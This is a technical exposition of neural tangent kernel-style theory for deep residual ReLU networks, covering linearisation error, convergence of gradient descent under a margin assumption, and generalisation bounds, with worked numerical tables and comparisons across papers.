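The errors at the switched units of a layer form a vector e with at most s non-zero entries, where s is of order mτ^(2/3). Its norm is at most that of the vector of changes in the pre-activations. The later layers carry e to the output. Since the output vector v has norm √m, the bound on the product of the layers limits the effect of e on the output to C√m‖e‖. This bound is too weak because the linear prediction can be just as large, so the proof must also use the fact that most entries of e are zero.

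The effect is easy to bound in the last hidden layer. Only the s entries of v that belong to switched units contribute, and they form a vector of norm √s, so the effect is at most √s‖e‖, which is of order τ^(1/3)√m‖e‖.

The same square root determines how much the gradient changes. The output's gradient with respect to the last hidden layer's weights has one column per unit, equal to plus or minus x_L if the unit is on and zero if it is off. About half the units are on. If 1% of all units switch, those switches alone change the gradient by about √0.02, or 14%, of its length. For plain networks, Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that the gradient's relative change is of order τ^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors and powers of the depth.

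In earlier layers, the weights of later layers spread e over all units, so we can no longer pick out s entries of v. We first fix a vector e of length one and keep the weights at their initial values. The output is then a sum over the m units of the last hidden layer, each contributing a random number of size about 1/√m. These contributions largely cancel, as they do in the network's output at initialisation, so the sum is typically of order 1, not √m. The probability that it exceeds t is at most 2exp(−ct²) for some constant c.

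A union bound extends this to all vectors with at most s non-zero entries. For each choice of s positions, a net with at most 9^s points covers the vectors of length one. Over all choices of positions there are at most (9m)^s points, and the logarithm of this number is of order s log m. The effect is therefore at most of order √(s log m) for all sparse vectors at once. If s were as large as m, this would be no better than the general bound. For the bound to hold at all L layers, s log m must be at least a constant multiple of log(L/δ), so depth again enters only through its logarithm.

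Frei and colleagues extend the bound to changed weights. For every network in the neighbourhood, and every vector a of length one with at most s non-zero entries,

|vᵀ H_l^{L+1} a| ≤ C (τ√m + √(s log m))

With s of order mτ^(2/3), the second term is of order τ^(1/3)√(m log m), and it is larger than τ√m.

(The printed proof treats the product of the changed middle layers as independent of the last random matrix, which is not true of trained weights. One can close this gap by replacing the changed layers with the initial ones, one at a time. Each replacement moves a matrix by at most τ and switches at most s units, which produces another sparse vector. Every such effect carries a factor θ, so L replacements cost only a constant factor.)

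### The semi-smoothness inequality

These bounds can now be combined. To get from W to W′, change the layers one at a time, so that the layers before the current one already have their new weights and those after it still have the old ones. Write Σ_l and Σ′_l for the activation patterns of the two networks. The change at layer l is then

(Σ′_l W′_lᵀ − Σ_l W_lᵀ) x′_{l−1} = Σ_l (W′_l − W_l)ᵀ x_{l−1} + (Σ′_l − Σ_l) W′_lᵀ x′_{l−1} + Σ_l (W′_l − W_l)ᵀ (x′_{l−1} − x_{l−1})

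The term Σ_l (W′_l − W_l)ᵀ x_{l−1} is the first-order change given by the gradient. The term containing Σ′_l − Σ_l is the error at the units that switched, so the sparse-vector bound applies to it. The remaining term is the product of a change in the weights and a change in the incoming signal, as in the chain of two units.

Let lin(x) be the gradient's full prediction for the output, that is, the sum over all layers of ⟨W′_l − W_l, ∇_{W_l} f_W(x)⟩, where ⟨A, B⟩ multiplies matching entries of two matrices and adds up the results. Sending each part through the later layers and summing, with a factor θ for every middle layer, gives

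|f_{W′}(x) − f_W(x) − lin(x)| ≤ C τ^(1/3)√(m log m) h(W′, W) + C√m h(W′, W)²

for every input x of length one and all W and W′ in the neighbourhood. (Frei and colleagues state only the upper half, but their proof gives both.)

A smooth function would have only the squared term, which shrinks to a quarter when the change in the weights is halved. The term from the switches is only halved, as is the linear prediction, so making the switches less important requires a smaller τ rather than smaller steps. This is because the ReLU function has a kink at zero. A unit with a pre-activation of exactly zero counts as off, so the gradient predicts no response to a small increase u, but the output rises by u. The error is therefore as large as the change itself, however small u is. Allen-Zhu and colleagues introduced the name semi-smoothness for an inequality of this form, which they proved for the training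 loss of plain networks.

Frei and colleagues derive a version for the training loss as well. The curvature of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, so a change of Δ in an output adds at most Δ²/8 to the loss beyond its linear effect, and Δ is at most C√m h. The loss thus differs from its own linear prediction by at most

C τ^(1/3)√(m log m) h(W′, W) E_S(W) + C m h(W′, W)²

in the upward direction, which is the one that matters for training. The surrogate error E_S(W) appears because each example's error is multiplied by the slope of the loss at that example. As the network fits its training data, the harm that switches can do to a gradient step shrinks too.

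Allen-Zhu and colleagues also looked at practical training, where weights often move further than their theory allows. They trained VGG19, a convolutional network with 19 layers and no skip connections, on CIFAR-10 and plotted the loss around the current weights at six stages of training. The gradient was still large, and gradient steps still lowered the loss. This is encouraging for gradient descent, but it isn't evidence that the network was close to linear, because gradient steps can also lower the loss of a strongly non-linear function.

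### The linearisation error

To compare a network with its starting point, let W be the initial weights W^(0) and W′ any weights in the neighbourhood. Then h is at most 3τ, and the inequality gives an error of at most

C τ^(4/3)√(m log m) + C τ²√m

with a new constant. For τ ≤ 1 and large m the term with τ² is the smaller of the two, so the error is of order τ^(4/3)√(m log m). This bound has no factor that grows with depth, whereas the corresponding bound of Cao and Gu for plain networks has a factor of L⁴.

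The output's gradient has a length of order √m, so the linear prediction can be as large as a constant times τ√m. Relative to this size, the error is of order τ^(1/3)√(log m), which is small if τ is well below (log m)^(−3/2). The same power of log m appears in the upper limit on τ in Frei and colleagues' theorem on gradient descent.

For the error to be small in absolute terms, the neighbourhood must be smaller, with τ below roughly m^(−3/8), ignoring logarithms. Outputs can already change by a constant amount when τ is of order m^(−1/2), which is much smaller than m^(−3/8) in a very wide network. The table shows the bounds for τ = 1/√m with all constants set to 1, so the linear prediction can be as large as 1.

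| Width m | Radius τ | Switched units per layer | Share of the layer | Linearisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.01 | 464 | 4.6% | 0.65 |
| 10⁶ | 0.001 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.37 |
| 10⁹ | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.14 |
| 10¹² | 0.000001 | 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.05 |

More units switch in a wider layer, but they make up a smaller share of it. The error equals m^(−1/6)√(log m), which falls very slowly. Starting from a width of 10⁶, reducing the error tenfold takes a layer about ten million times wider, so the guarantee is weak at any width people use. Allen-Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the large polynomial factors in their bounds to the worst-case treatment of the kinks, and they expect much better bounds for smooth activation functions.

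In the limit of infinite width, the error of the linear approximation disappears and the network trains like a linear model. Its behaviour then depends only on the neural tangent kernel, which is the inner product of the network's gradients with respect to its weights at each pair of inputs. At finite width, gradient descent has to reach a small training error before the weights leave the region where the linear approximation holds.

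## How gradient descent reaches small training error close to its starting point

A large surrogate error produces a large gradient unless the gradients from different examples cancel, in which case gradient descent could stall at a high error. Frei and colleagues rule this out with an assumption about the data. They then show that the loss falls at every step and that the weights have moved only a short distance by the time the surrogate error is small.

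### The margin assumption

Let u be a random vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The quantity σ(uᵀx) is a random ReLU feature of the input x. A reference function averages such features over all u, with a coefficient c(u) between −1 and 1 for each:

f(x) = E_u [ c(u) σ(uᵀx) ]

The assumption is that some function f of this form satisfies y f(x) ≥ γ > 0 for every input-label pair (x, y) that can occur. Such an f is an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, whose hidden weights are random and whose output weights are the coefficients. For an input of length one, a single feature averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so γ is at most 0.40.

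Suppose a linear classifier separates the classes, so that y wᵀx ≥ ρ for some vector w of length one. Let c(u) = 1 when wᵀu is positive and −1 otherwise. The reference function is then f(x) = wᵀx/√(2π), and the assumption holds with γ = ρ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40ρ.

Cao and Gu, who introduced the assumption for plain networks, note that it is strictly weaker than linear separability. For example, let (1, 0) and (−1, 0) belong to class +1, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) to class −1. No straight line separates the classes, but if c(u) = 1 when |u_1| > |u_2| and −1 otherwise, then f is about 0.165 at the first pair of points and −0.165 at the second, so γ is about 0.165.

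The assumption excludes label noise, because if the same input could occur with both labels, f(x) would have to be both at least γ and at most −γ. It also requires inputs from different classes to be at least 5γ apart, because their values of f differ by at least 2γ and f changes by at most 0.40 times the distance between two inputs.

Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, since no classifier can predict coin-toss labels. Cao and Gu require the margin γ only on the training examples, where even coin-toss labels may have a tiny one. If every y_i f(x_i) is at least γ, so is their average. For coin-toss labels, the largest average that any reference function achieves is, in expectation, the Rademacher complexity of the reference functions, which is at most 1/√(2n). With 50,000 examples, the margin is therefore at most about 0.003 on average, and this bound shrinks as n grows. For true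 labels that satisfy the assumption, γ does not depend on n.

### How the skip connections carry the margin upwards

Frei and colleagues use only the gradient of the last hidden layer's weights. With the activation patterns and signals of the initial network, unit j of that layer has the gradient (up to its sign, which doesn't affect its length)

g_j = (1/n) Σ a_i y_i s_ij x_{L,i}

Here x_{L,i} is the layer's input for example i, and s_ij is 1 if unit j is on for that example and 0 otherwise. The example's surrogate term under the current weights is a_i = 1/(1 + exp(y_i f_W(x_i))). Suppose there is a unit vector α with y_i αᵀx_{L,i} ≥ γ/4 for every example. Then every term in the sum has a non-negative component along α, so the terms cannot cancel.

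The margin assumption supplies such a direction after the first layer. That layer's weight vectors, multiplied by √(m/2), are m independent draws of u, so its outputs are a random sample of the features in the reference function. The vector with entries c(u_j)/√m has length at most one, and its inner product with x_1 has mean √2 f(x). Let α be this vector rescaled to length one. If m is at least of order γ^(−2)(d log(1/γ) + log(L/δ)), the sampling error is small enough that y αᵀx_1 ≥ γ/2 for every input. In the four-point example, αᵀx_1 adds the outputs of the units whose weight vectors lie nearer the horizontal axis and subtracts the outputs of the others.

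In a residual network the same α still works at the top, because each middle layer adds to the signal without replacing it:

αᵀx_L = αᵀx_1 + θ Σ αᵀσ(W_lᵀx_{l−1}), summed over l = 2, …, L

A branch's output before scaling has length at most ‖W_l‖‖x_{l−1}‖, which is below about 2.9 at initialisation. The branches together can therefore change αᵀx by at most 2.9θL. If this is no more than γ/4, a margin of at least γ/4 remains at x_L. In Cao and Gu's plain networks, every layer replaces its input, and the guaranteed margin halves from each layer to the next.

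This step requires θL to be less than about γ/12, which is a stronger condition than the theorem's stated limit on θ of order 1/L. The value 0.0035/L from the bound on the product of layers is small enough for margins above 0.04, but for smaller margins θ has to shrink in proportion to γ. A finer estimate avoids this when the coefficients c(u) average to zero, as in both examples above. In that case the positive and negative entries of α nearly balance, and the middle layers' random weights are independent of α, so for a given input a branch contributes only about 1/√m along α. The features that separate the classes all come from the first layer, and the proof only requires that the middle layers disturb them little.

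### A lower bound on the gradient

For each training example about half the units of a wide last hidden layer are on, and with high probability the share is at least 49% for all n examples. The sum of squared lengths of m vectors is at least m times the squared length of their average, so

Σ_j ‖g_j‖² ≥ m ‖(1/m) Σ_j g_j‖² ≥ m (0.49 · (γ/4) · E_S(W))² ≥ mγ² E_S(W)²/67

The direction α doesn't depend on the surrogate terms a_i, so this holds for all values of a_i at once. These terms can come from a trained network even though the signals and activation patterns come from the initial one.

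The true gradient uses the current signals and patterns. To allow for the difference, Frei and colleagues first show that at least mγ²/141 units have a g_j of length at least about γE_S(W)/12. If τ is at most a small constant times γ³, too few units switch to affect most of these, and the signals change too little to shorten their gradients much. Keeping only these units gives

‖∇_{W_{L+1}} L_S(W)‖_F² ≥ c m γ⁴ E_S(W)²

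for every network in the neighbourhood, with c about 1/38,000. One factor of γ² is the share of units counted, and the other is the squared length of each unit's gradient.

(This proof counts the switched units for one input but then treats them as the switched units for all n examples, which could be many more. Cao and Gu's argument for plain networks closes the gap. They compare the whole gradient matrix with its initial-pattern version, one example at a time, and average the differences. The relative error is then of order τ^(1/3), so the same limit on τ is enough, and the bound improves from γ⁴ to γ².)

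The lower bound, together with the upper bounds on the layers' gradients, implies that the length of the whole gradient is proportional to √m E_S(W), up to a factor that depends only on the margin.

### One step of gradient descent

For one gradient step, the linear prediction for the change in the loss is −η times the sum of the squared gradient norms, and the last hidden layer alone makes this at most −cηmγ⁴E_S². The semi-smoothness inequality limits how far the true change can exceed the prediction, in terms of the weighted distance h. The factor θ in both h and the middle layers' gradients keeps their total contribution small, so h is at most Cη√m E_S at any depth, and

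L_S(W^(k+1)) − L_S(W^(k)) ≤ ηm E_S(W^(k))² ( −cγ⁴ + C τ^(1/3)√(log m) + Cηm )

The term with τ comes from units that switch, and the term ηm from the curvature of the loss and the interaction between layers. A smaller step size reduces only the curvature term, so the proof needs a separate limit on τ. If

τ ≤ νγ^12 (log m)^(−3/2) and η ≤ ν′γ⁴/m

for small enough constants ν and ν′, the negative term is at least twice as large as the other two combined. The loss then falls at every step, by at least (c/2)ηmγ⁴E_S(W^(k))².

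### How far the weights travel

At initialisation the output for one example is of order 1. The largest of n outputs is at most C√log(n/δ), and so is the initial loss, up to a constant. The loss is never negative, so the decreases over all K steps cannot add up to more than this. Dividing by the constants gives

Σ E_S(W^(k))² ≤ C √log(n/δ) / (ηmγ⁴), summed over k = 0, …, K − 1

The smallest of K numbers is at most their average, so at least one iterate (the set of weights after some number of steps) satisfies

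E_S(W^(k)) ≤ C (log(n/δ))^(1/4) / (γ² √(Kηm))

With the largest allowed step size, gradient descent takes on the order of γ^(−8)ε^(−2)√log(n/δ) steps to reach a surrogate error of ε. Halving ε quadruples the number of steps, but the number does not depend on the network's width or depth.

The same sum limits the distance travelled. A matrix moves by at most η times the sum of its gradient norms, which is at most Cη√m Σ E_S(W^(k)). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds a sum of k numbers by √k times the square root of the sum of their squares. After k steps, therefore,

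‖W_l^(k) − W_l^(0)‖_F ≤ C √(kη) γ^(−2) (log(n/δ))^(1/4)

For a middle layer the bound is θ times this, so at θ = 1/100 it is a hundred times smaller. The bound allows the weights to move a total distance of order √log(n/δ)/(γ⁴ε√m) to reach a surrogate error of ε, and this distance falls to a tenth when the network is a hundred times wider.

The gradient bounds and semi-smoothness hold only inside the neighbourhood, but the proof that the weights stay there relies on them. Induction on the number of steps avoids this circularity. Suppose that all iterates before step k are within τ/2 of the start. The surrogate error is at most 1, so one more step moves each matrix by at most Cη√m, which is below τ/2 if η is at most a small constant times τ/√m. The new iterate is then within τ of the start, where all the bounds apply, including those for the step just taken. If kη is at most a small constant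 times τ²γ⁴/√log(n/δ), the distance bound implies that the new iterate is in fact within τ/2, and the induction continues.

There must also be a radius that is large enough for the weights to reach the target and small enough for the loss to keep falling. This requires

C √log(n/δ) / (γ⁴ε√m) ≤ τ ≤ νγ^12 (log m)^(−3/2)

and such a τ exists once m/(log m)³ is at least a constant times γ^(−32)ε^(−2)log(n/δ). In the four-point example, γ^(−32) is already about 10^25. With the improved gradient bound the exponent drops to 16 and the figure to about 3 × 10^12, still far beyond any practical layer. The theorem establishes that a sufficient width exists and shows how slowly it grows with depth, but the figure itself has no practical use.

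### The theorem on gradient descent

The full statement of Frei and colleagues' theorem is as follows. Start from random Gaussian weights, let θ be at most a sufficiently small constant divided by L, and let the margin assumption hold. There are constants ν, ν′, ν″, C and C′ such that, if

τ ≤ νγ^12 (log m)^(−3/2)

η ≤ ν′ min(τ/√m, γ⁴/m)

Kη ≤ ν″τ²γ⁴/√log(n/δ)

and m is at least C′ times each entry in the left column below, then two things hold with probability at least 1 − δ. All of W^(1), …, W^(K) lie in the neighbourhood of radius τ, and at least one of W^(0), …, W^(K−1) has a surrogate error of at most C(log(n/δ))^(1/4)/(γ²√(Kηm)).

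| Required width, up to a constant | What it ensures |
|---|---|
| τ^(−4/3) d log(m/(τδ)) | Few units switch, whatever the input |
| d log(mL/δ) | Signals keep a bounded length in every layer |
| τ^(−2/3) log(L/δ)/log m | Switched units have little effect on the output |
| γ^(−2) (d log(1/γ) + log(L/δ)) | The first layer reproduces the reference function closely |
| log(n/δ) | About half the last hidden layer is on for each training example |

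Depth and the number of examples appear only in logarithms. With the largest radius allowed, the top entry is of order γ^(−16)d, ignoring logarithms.

The error guarantee holds for one iterate, which need not be the last. The loss falls at every step, but the surrogate error can rise. An example that the network gets badly wrong has a surrogate term near 1 and possibly a very large loss, so a step may greatly reduce that loss while slightly worsening the fit to many other examples. This matters little in practice because we can compute the surrogate error on the training set after every step and keep the best weights, as Cao and Gu's version of the algorithm does.

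For a very small target, the difference disappears. If some iterate has a surrogate error of ε ≤ 1/(2n), each example's term is at most 1/2, so the logistic loss is at most 1.4 times the surrogate error. The logistic loss can only fall after that, and it is never smaller than the surrogate error, so all later iterates up to step K have a surrogate error of at most 1.4ε. But guaranteeing such a small error requires a width of order n², whereas the theorem otherwise requires only order log n.

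### Proofs that make no assumption about the labels

Many convergence proofs assume only that any two training inputs are at least a distance φ apart. Separated inputs activate different sets of units, so their gradients cannot cancel completely, whatever the labels are. Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for plain networks. *Convergence Theory of Learning Over-parameterized ResNet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient descent on residual networks brings the squared loss as close to zero as desired. When θ is at most of order 1/(L log m), the theorem requires a width that is at least L and, ignoring logarithms, of order n^24 φ^(−8). For n = 50,000 training examples, n^24 is about 6 × 10^112.

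These theorems hold for random labels as well as true ones, so they cannot by themselves imply good predictions on new data. Cao and Gu identified the point where an attempt to derive generalisation from them fails. Their descent argument uses a general lower bound of B√m E_S(W) on the norm of the last layer's gradient. In Frei and colleagues' analysis, B is of order γ², independent of the training set size n. If the inputs are only assumed to be separated, B falls like a power of 1/n. The distance needed to reach a given training error is proportional to 1/B², so in this case it grows with n, and the resulting bound on the test error does not shrink.

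Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, relies explicitly on the network's ability to memorise the training data. He trains the output weights too, and tracks only the n vectors that enter the output layer, one for each training example. If these vectors are linearly independent, the output weights can be chosen to fit any labels exactly, and Nguyen proves that the vectors remain independent during training. The last hidden layer needs at least n units, but the other layers can be narrow. Exactly n units are enough from specially chosen starting weights, while random Gaussian weights require on the order of n² units in networks with one hidden layer and roughly n³ in deeper ones, with the depth treated as a constant.

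*A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Noy, Xu and colleagues, 2021) also lowers the power of n. According to the paper, the best earlier width condition for plain ReLU networks with all layers wide was n^8 L^12, due to Zou and Gu (2019), which would require about 10^172 weights for ImageNet and 1,001 layers. The paper reduces the condition to n²L, but for a different training procedure, in which a separate, untrained random network determines which units are on for each example. No unit can then switch during training, which removes the main difficulty of the ReLU proofs. After training, Noy and colleagues convert the result into an ordinary ReLU network with the same outputs on the training set.

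Even a width of n²L is far more than fitting the training data requires. For CIFAR-10 and three hidden layers, that width would be 7.5 billion units per layer, but in the 2016 experiments on memorisation, a fully connected network of that depth fitted random labels with 1.7 million weights in total.

If the classes are separated by a margin, the required width no longer grows as a power of n. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, proved that a width polynomial in log n, log(1/ε) and log(1/δ) is enough for networks with one hidden layer. They assume a margin under the neural tangent kernel, which means that the gradients of a very wide network at its starting weights separate the classes. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?*, extended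 this result to deep plain networks. They found that the error of the linear approximation only has to stay below a constant, whereas earlier proofs required it to be close to zero. They also allow a small share of the training examples to violate the margin.

Chen and colleagues give the clearest evidence of how much the assumption on the labels matters, because they applied the same method with and without a margin. The required width is of order n^12 L^22 when the inputs are only separated, but polylogarithmic in n and polynomial in L when there is a margin.

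| Source | Network | Assumption on the data | Width, ignoring logarithms and φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Plain | Separated inputs | n^24 L^12 |
| Zhang, Yu and colleagues | Residual, θ of order 1/(L log m) | Separated inputs | n^24, and at least L |
| Zou and Gu | Plain | Separated inputs | n^8 L^12 |
| Noy and colleagues | Plain, fixed activation patterns | Separated inputs | n²L |
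| Chen and colleagues | Plain | Separated inputs | n^12 L^22 |
| Chen and colleagues | Plain | Constant margin | Polynomial in L |
| Frei and colleagues | Residual, θ of order 1/L | Margin γ | γ^(−32)ε^(−2) + γ^(−16)d |

The large powers of 1/γ in the last row come partly from measuring progress by the loss and then adding up the length of every step. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, instead measure the distance from the current weights W^(t) to a reference network V, which lies near the start and has a small loss. For plain networks they prove that

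‖W^(t+1) − V‖_F² ≤ ‖W^(t) − V‖_F² − η L_S(W^(t)) + 3η L_S(V)

As long as the current loss is more than three times the loss at V, each step brings the weights closer to V. Summing over T steps bounds the average loss by 3L_S(V) + ‖W^(0) − V‖_F²/(ηT). With a kernel margin γ, this bound is of order 1/(γ²T), ignoring logarithms, while Frei and colleagues' bound on the best surrogate error falls only as 1/√K. The required width is of order L^16/γ^8, which has a much smaller power of 1/γ but a large power of the depth L.

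Proofs for regression, which has no classes to separate, usually assume that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on the training inputs stays above zero. Li and colleagues call this a strong assumption because the eigenvalue tends to zero as the training set grows. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) avoids this assumption for deep ReLU networks and obtains the best possible rates in n, with a width polynomial in L, n and d.

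## Why staying close to initialisation keeps the generalisation gap small

Gradient descent reaches a small surrogate error on the training set before any weight matrix has moved further than τ from its initialisation. This tells us about error on new data only if the set of networks within that distance has a small Rademacher complexity R_τ. Frei and colleagues calculate R_τ almost as one would for a linear model, because every network in that set is nearly linear in its weights.

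### A linear part and an error

Write Δ_l = W_l − W_l^(0) for the change in the weights of layer l. The output of any network in the neighbourhood is then

f_W(x) = f_{W^(0)}(x) + Σ_l ⟨Δ_l, ∇_{W_l} f_{W^(0)}(x)⟩ + e_W(x)

The sum over layers is the linear prediction from the initial network, and e_W is the linearisation error, which is at most Cτ^(4/3)√(m log m). The best score a sum of functions can achieve against random signs is at most the sum of the best scores of its parts, so we can bound the three parts separately.

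The initial network is the same function for every member of the family. A single function has complexity zero, so this part adds nothing.

The error e_W adds at most its maximum size, Cτ^(4/3)√(m log m), because an average of numbers with random signs can't exceed the largest of them in absolute value. This estimate is pessimistic because it allows for the possibility that the error could match the random sign on every example, so it doesn't shrink as the number of examples n grows.

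The linear part needs a short calculation. For layer l, let

G_l = Σ ξ_i ∇_{W_l} f_{W^(0)}(x_i)

be the sum of the gradients at the n training inputs, each with its random sign. Layer l contributes ⟨Δ_l, G_l⟩/n to the score. The best choice of Δ_l points along G_l and has the full length τ, which gives τ‖G_l‖_F/n.

If all the gradients pointed the same way with the same sign, G_l would be n times as long as one of them. The random signs make them partly cancel. In the average of ‖G_l‖², every product of two different gradients carries a factor ξ_iξ_j, which is +1 as often as −1, so only the squares remain:

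E‖G_l‖_F² = Σ ‖∇_{W_l} f_{W^(0)}(x_i)‖_F²

The gradients have length at most C√m in the first and last hidden layers and at most θC√m in each middle layer. So, on average, ‖G_l‖_F is at most C√(nm) for the first and last hidden layers and θC√(nm) for the middle layers. With 10,000 examples, G_l is about 100 times as long as one gradient, rather than 10,000 times.

Adding up the layers gives

(τ/n) · C√(nm) · (1 + (L − 1)θ + 1) ≤ 3Cτ√(m/n)

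when θ is at most 1/L. This is where the residual scaling factor removes the sum over layers, as it did for the gradient of the loss. If all layers had the same gradient bound, the bracket would be L + 1, and Cao and Gu indeed have a factor of L at this point in their proof for plain networks.

The complexity of the neighbourhood is thus

R_τ ≤ C ( τ√(m/n) + τ^(4/3)√(m log m) )

### The generalisation theorem

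Frei and colleagues' theorem on generalisation combines this bound with the standard one on the gap. Let θ be at most a sufficiently small constant divided by L, and let τ be at most 1. Suppose the width m meets the conditions on switched units and signal lengths from the theorem on gradient descent. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the neighbourhood satisfies

P(y f_W(x) < 0) ≤ 2E_S(W) + C ( τ√(m/n) + τ^(4/3)√(m log m) ) + C √(log(1/δ)/n)

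The theorem needs no margin assumption and holds for any training method that ends in the neighbourhood, not only gradient descent. Its guarantee is useful only for a network with small E_S.

Both complexity terms contain √m, so a wider network might seem to generalise worse. But a wider network also needs to move less. Let κ = τ√m be the radius measured in units of 1/√m. In terms of κ,

R_τ ≤ C ( κ/√n + κ^(4/3) √(log m) / m^(1/6) )

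Gradient descent needs a κ of order √log(n/δ)/(γ⁴ε) to reach a surrogate error of ε, whatever the width, so the linear term κ/√n doesn't depend on the width. The error term falls as the width grows. Adding units therefore can't weaken the guarantee, even though the number of weights grows in proportion to m².

### Balancing the terms

Suppose we want a classification error of at most ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, set κ = 1/(γ⁴ε), so that gradient descent can bring E_S down to ε. The linear term is at most ε if

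1/(γ⁴ε√n) ≤ ε, that is, n ≥ γ^(−8) ε^(−4)

and the error term is at most ε if

γ^(−16/3) ε^(−4/3) m^(−1/6) ≤ ε, that is, m ≥ γ^(−32) ε^(−14)

The remaining term, √(log(1/δ)/n), is small enough when n ≥ ε^(−2), which already holds. The condition on signal lengths also requires m to be at least of order d.

This gives the main result of Frei and colleagues. Suppose the margin assumption holds, n is of order ε^(−4), and m is at least of order max(d, ε^(−14)). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, gradient descent with a step size of order γ⁴/m finds a network that misclassifies a new example with probability at most ε. It does so within K steps, where K is of order ε^(−2). The orders given for n, m and K leave out powers of 1/γ and logarithmic factors.

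(Their introduction gives ε^(−1) steps, but the proof needs ε^(−2). The proof also drops a factor of d from the condition on switched units. Restoring it requires m to be at least of order γ^16 ε⁴ d³ too, which matters only if d exceeds γ^(−16) ε^(−6), or more than a million at ε = 0.1.)

The number of examples scales as ε^(−4), so halving the error takes 16 times as many. The usual exponent is 2, because the gap for a family of fixed complexity falls like 1/√n. Here a more accurate fit also requires a larger neighbourhood, with κ proportional to 1/ε, which adds a further factor of ε^(−2).

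The exponent 14 comes from the ReLU's kinks, which make the error term fall only as m^(−1/6). This term is as small as the linear term when m = κ²n³, which equals ε^(−14) for κ of order 1/ε and n of order ε^(−4). Ignoring the dependence on γ, the width needed for a small training error grows only as ε^(−2). At ε = 0.1 these factors are 10^14 and 100, so almost all of the required width is needed to make the linear approximation accurate enough for the generalisation bound.

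### The bound in numbers

At ε = 0.1, ignoring logarithms and setting γ and all constants to 1, the result asks for n = 10⁴ examples and a width of m = 10^14. The radius is τ = 1/(ε√m) = 10^(−6). The two complexity terms are then

τ√(m/n) = 10^(−6) × 10^7 / 10² = 0.1

τ^(4/3)√m = 10^(−8) × 10^7 = 0.1

as they should be. A middle layer's initial matrix has a Frobenius norm of √(2m), or about 1.4 × 10^7, so training changes it by less than one part in ten trillion.

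| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples n | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| Width m | 10^14 | 10^28 |
| Weights in each middle layer | 10^28 | 10^56 |
| Radius τ | 10^(−6) | 10^(−12) |
| Initial norm of a middle layer's matrix | 1.4 × 10^7 | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| Gradient descent steps K | 100 | 10,000 |
| Linear term | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Error term | 0.1 | 0.01 |

These figures are optimistic. Restoring the factor √(log m) in the error term raises the width at ε = 0.1 from 10^14 to about 8 × 10^18. The figures also assume a margin γ of 1, but γ is at most 0.40, which two opposite points with different labels reach. At this maximum, γ^(−8) multiplies the number of examples by about 1,600, and γ^(−32) multiplies the width by about 6 × 10^12.

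The theorem shows that generalisation is possible in principle under extreme overparameterisation. In the example with ε = 0.1, each middle layer has 10^24 times as many weights as there are training examples, and the guarantee would still hold if the layers were wider. No practical network comes near these sizes, so the theorem doesn't explain why any particular trained network generalises.

### Sharper bounds from the same regime

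The neighbourhood in the theorem has a radius chosen in advance from γ and ε. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, calculate the distance from the training data instead. They study a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on the squared loss with fixed output weights. Let H be the matrix of neural tangent kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and y the vector of labels. In a linear model, the shortest change of weights that fits the labels has squared length yᵀH^(−1)y, and a wide enough network with small starting weights moves about as far. This leads to a generalisation bound of

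√( 2 yᵀH^(−1)y / n )

which doesn't depend on the width and can be computed before training.

The bound distinguishes true labels from random ones. For labels chosen by coin toss, yᵀH^(−1)y is on average the sum of the reciprocals of H's eigenvalues. When the inputs have length one, the diagonal entries of H are all 1/2, so its n eigenvalues add up to n/2 and their reciprocals add up to at least 2n. The average of the squared bound is therefore at least 4, although no classification error can exceed 1. Labels that lie mostly along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues give a much smaller value, because the weights move less to fit them. Arora and colleagues found that the true labels for two classes of CIFAR images and two classes of MNIST handwritten digits line up with those eigenvectors far better than random labels do. Gradient descent also fits the true labels faster for this reason.

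Li and colleagues improve the number of examples for deep plain networks. Their comparison with a nearby reference network shows that the weights need to travel a distance that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, not like 1/ε. They also use a sharper inequality for the gap. Ignoring logarithms and a term of order 1/n, it bounds the gap by

R_τ √(training loss) + R_τ²

When the training loss is close to zero, only R_τ² remains, which is of order 1/n. With a kernel margin γ, the logistic loss on new data, averaged over the training steps, is of order 1/(γ²n) times a power of the depth. Halving this loss takes twice as many examples instead of 16 times as many. This dependence on n and γ is the best possible, apart from logarithms and the depth factor.

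This theorem still needs a width of order n³, times d and powers of the depth and 1/γ. The exponent is 3 for the same reason as before, because m = n³ makes m^(−1/6) equal to 1/√n. Li and colleagues leave open whether a width polylogarithmic in n would be enough, as it is for networks with one hidden layer. They also leave residual networks for future work. The regression rates in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* also hold for stochastic gradient descent, and training takes no more gradient calculations than a kernel method does.

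In a small experiment, Li and colleagues tested how the error depends on n and d, using a version of the four-point example in which the label depends on the first two coordinates and the other coordinates are random signs. The predicted loss for such data is of order d²/n. Networks with one hidden layer of 128 units had a test error of about 0.15 d²/n, both when n varied at d = 6 and when d varied at n = 64. The predicted rate therefore appeared at a width far below what the proof requires, since the factor n³ alone is 262,144 at n = 64. However, the problem is so small that at d = 6 a random training set of 64 examples contains about 63% of the 64 possible inputs.

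### An objection to uniform convergence

The theorem of Frei and colleagues relies on uniform convergence, meaning that training and test error are close for all networks in a set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that this approach can fail however carefully one chooses the set.

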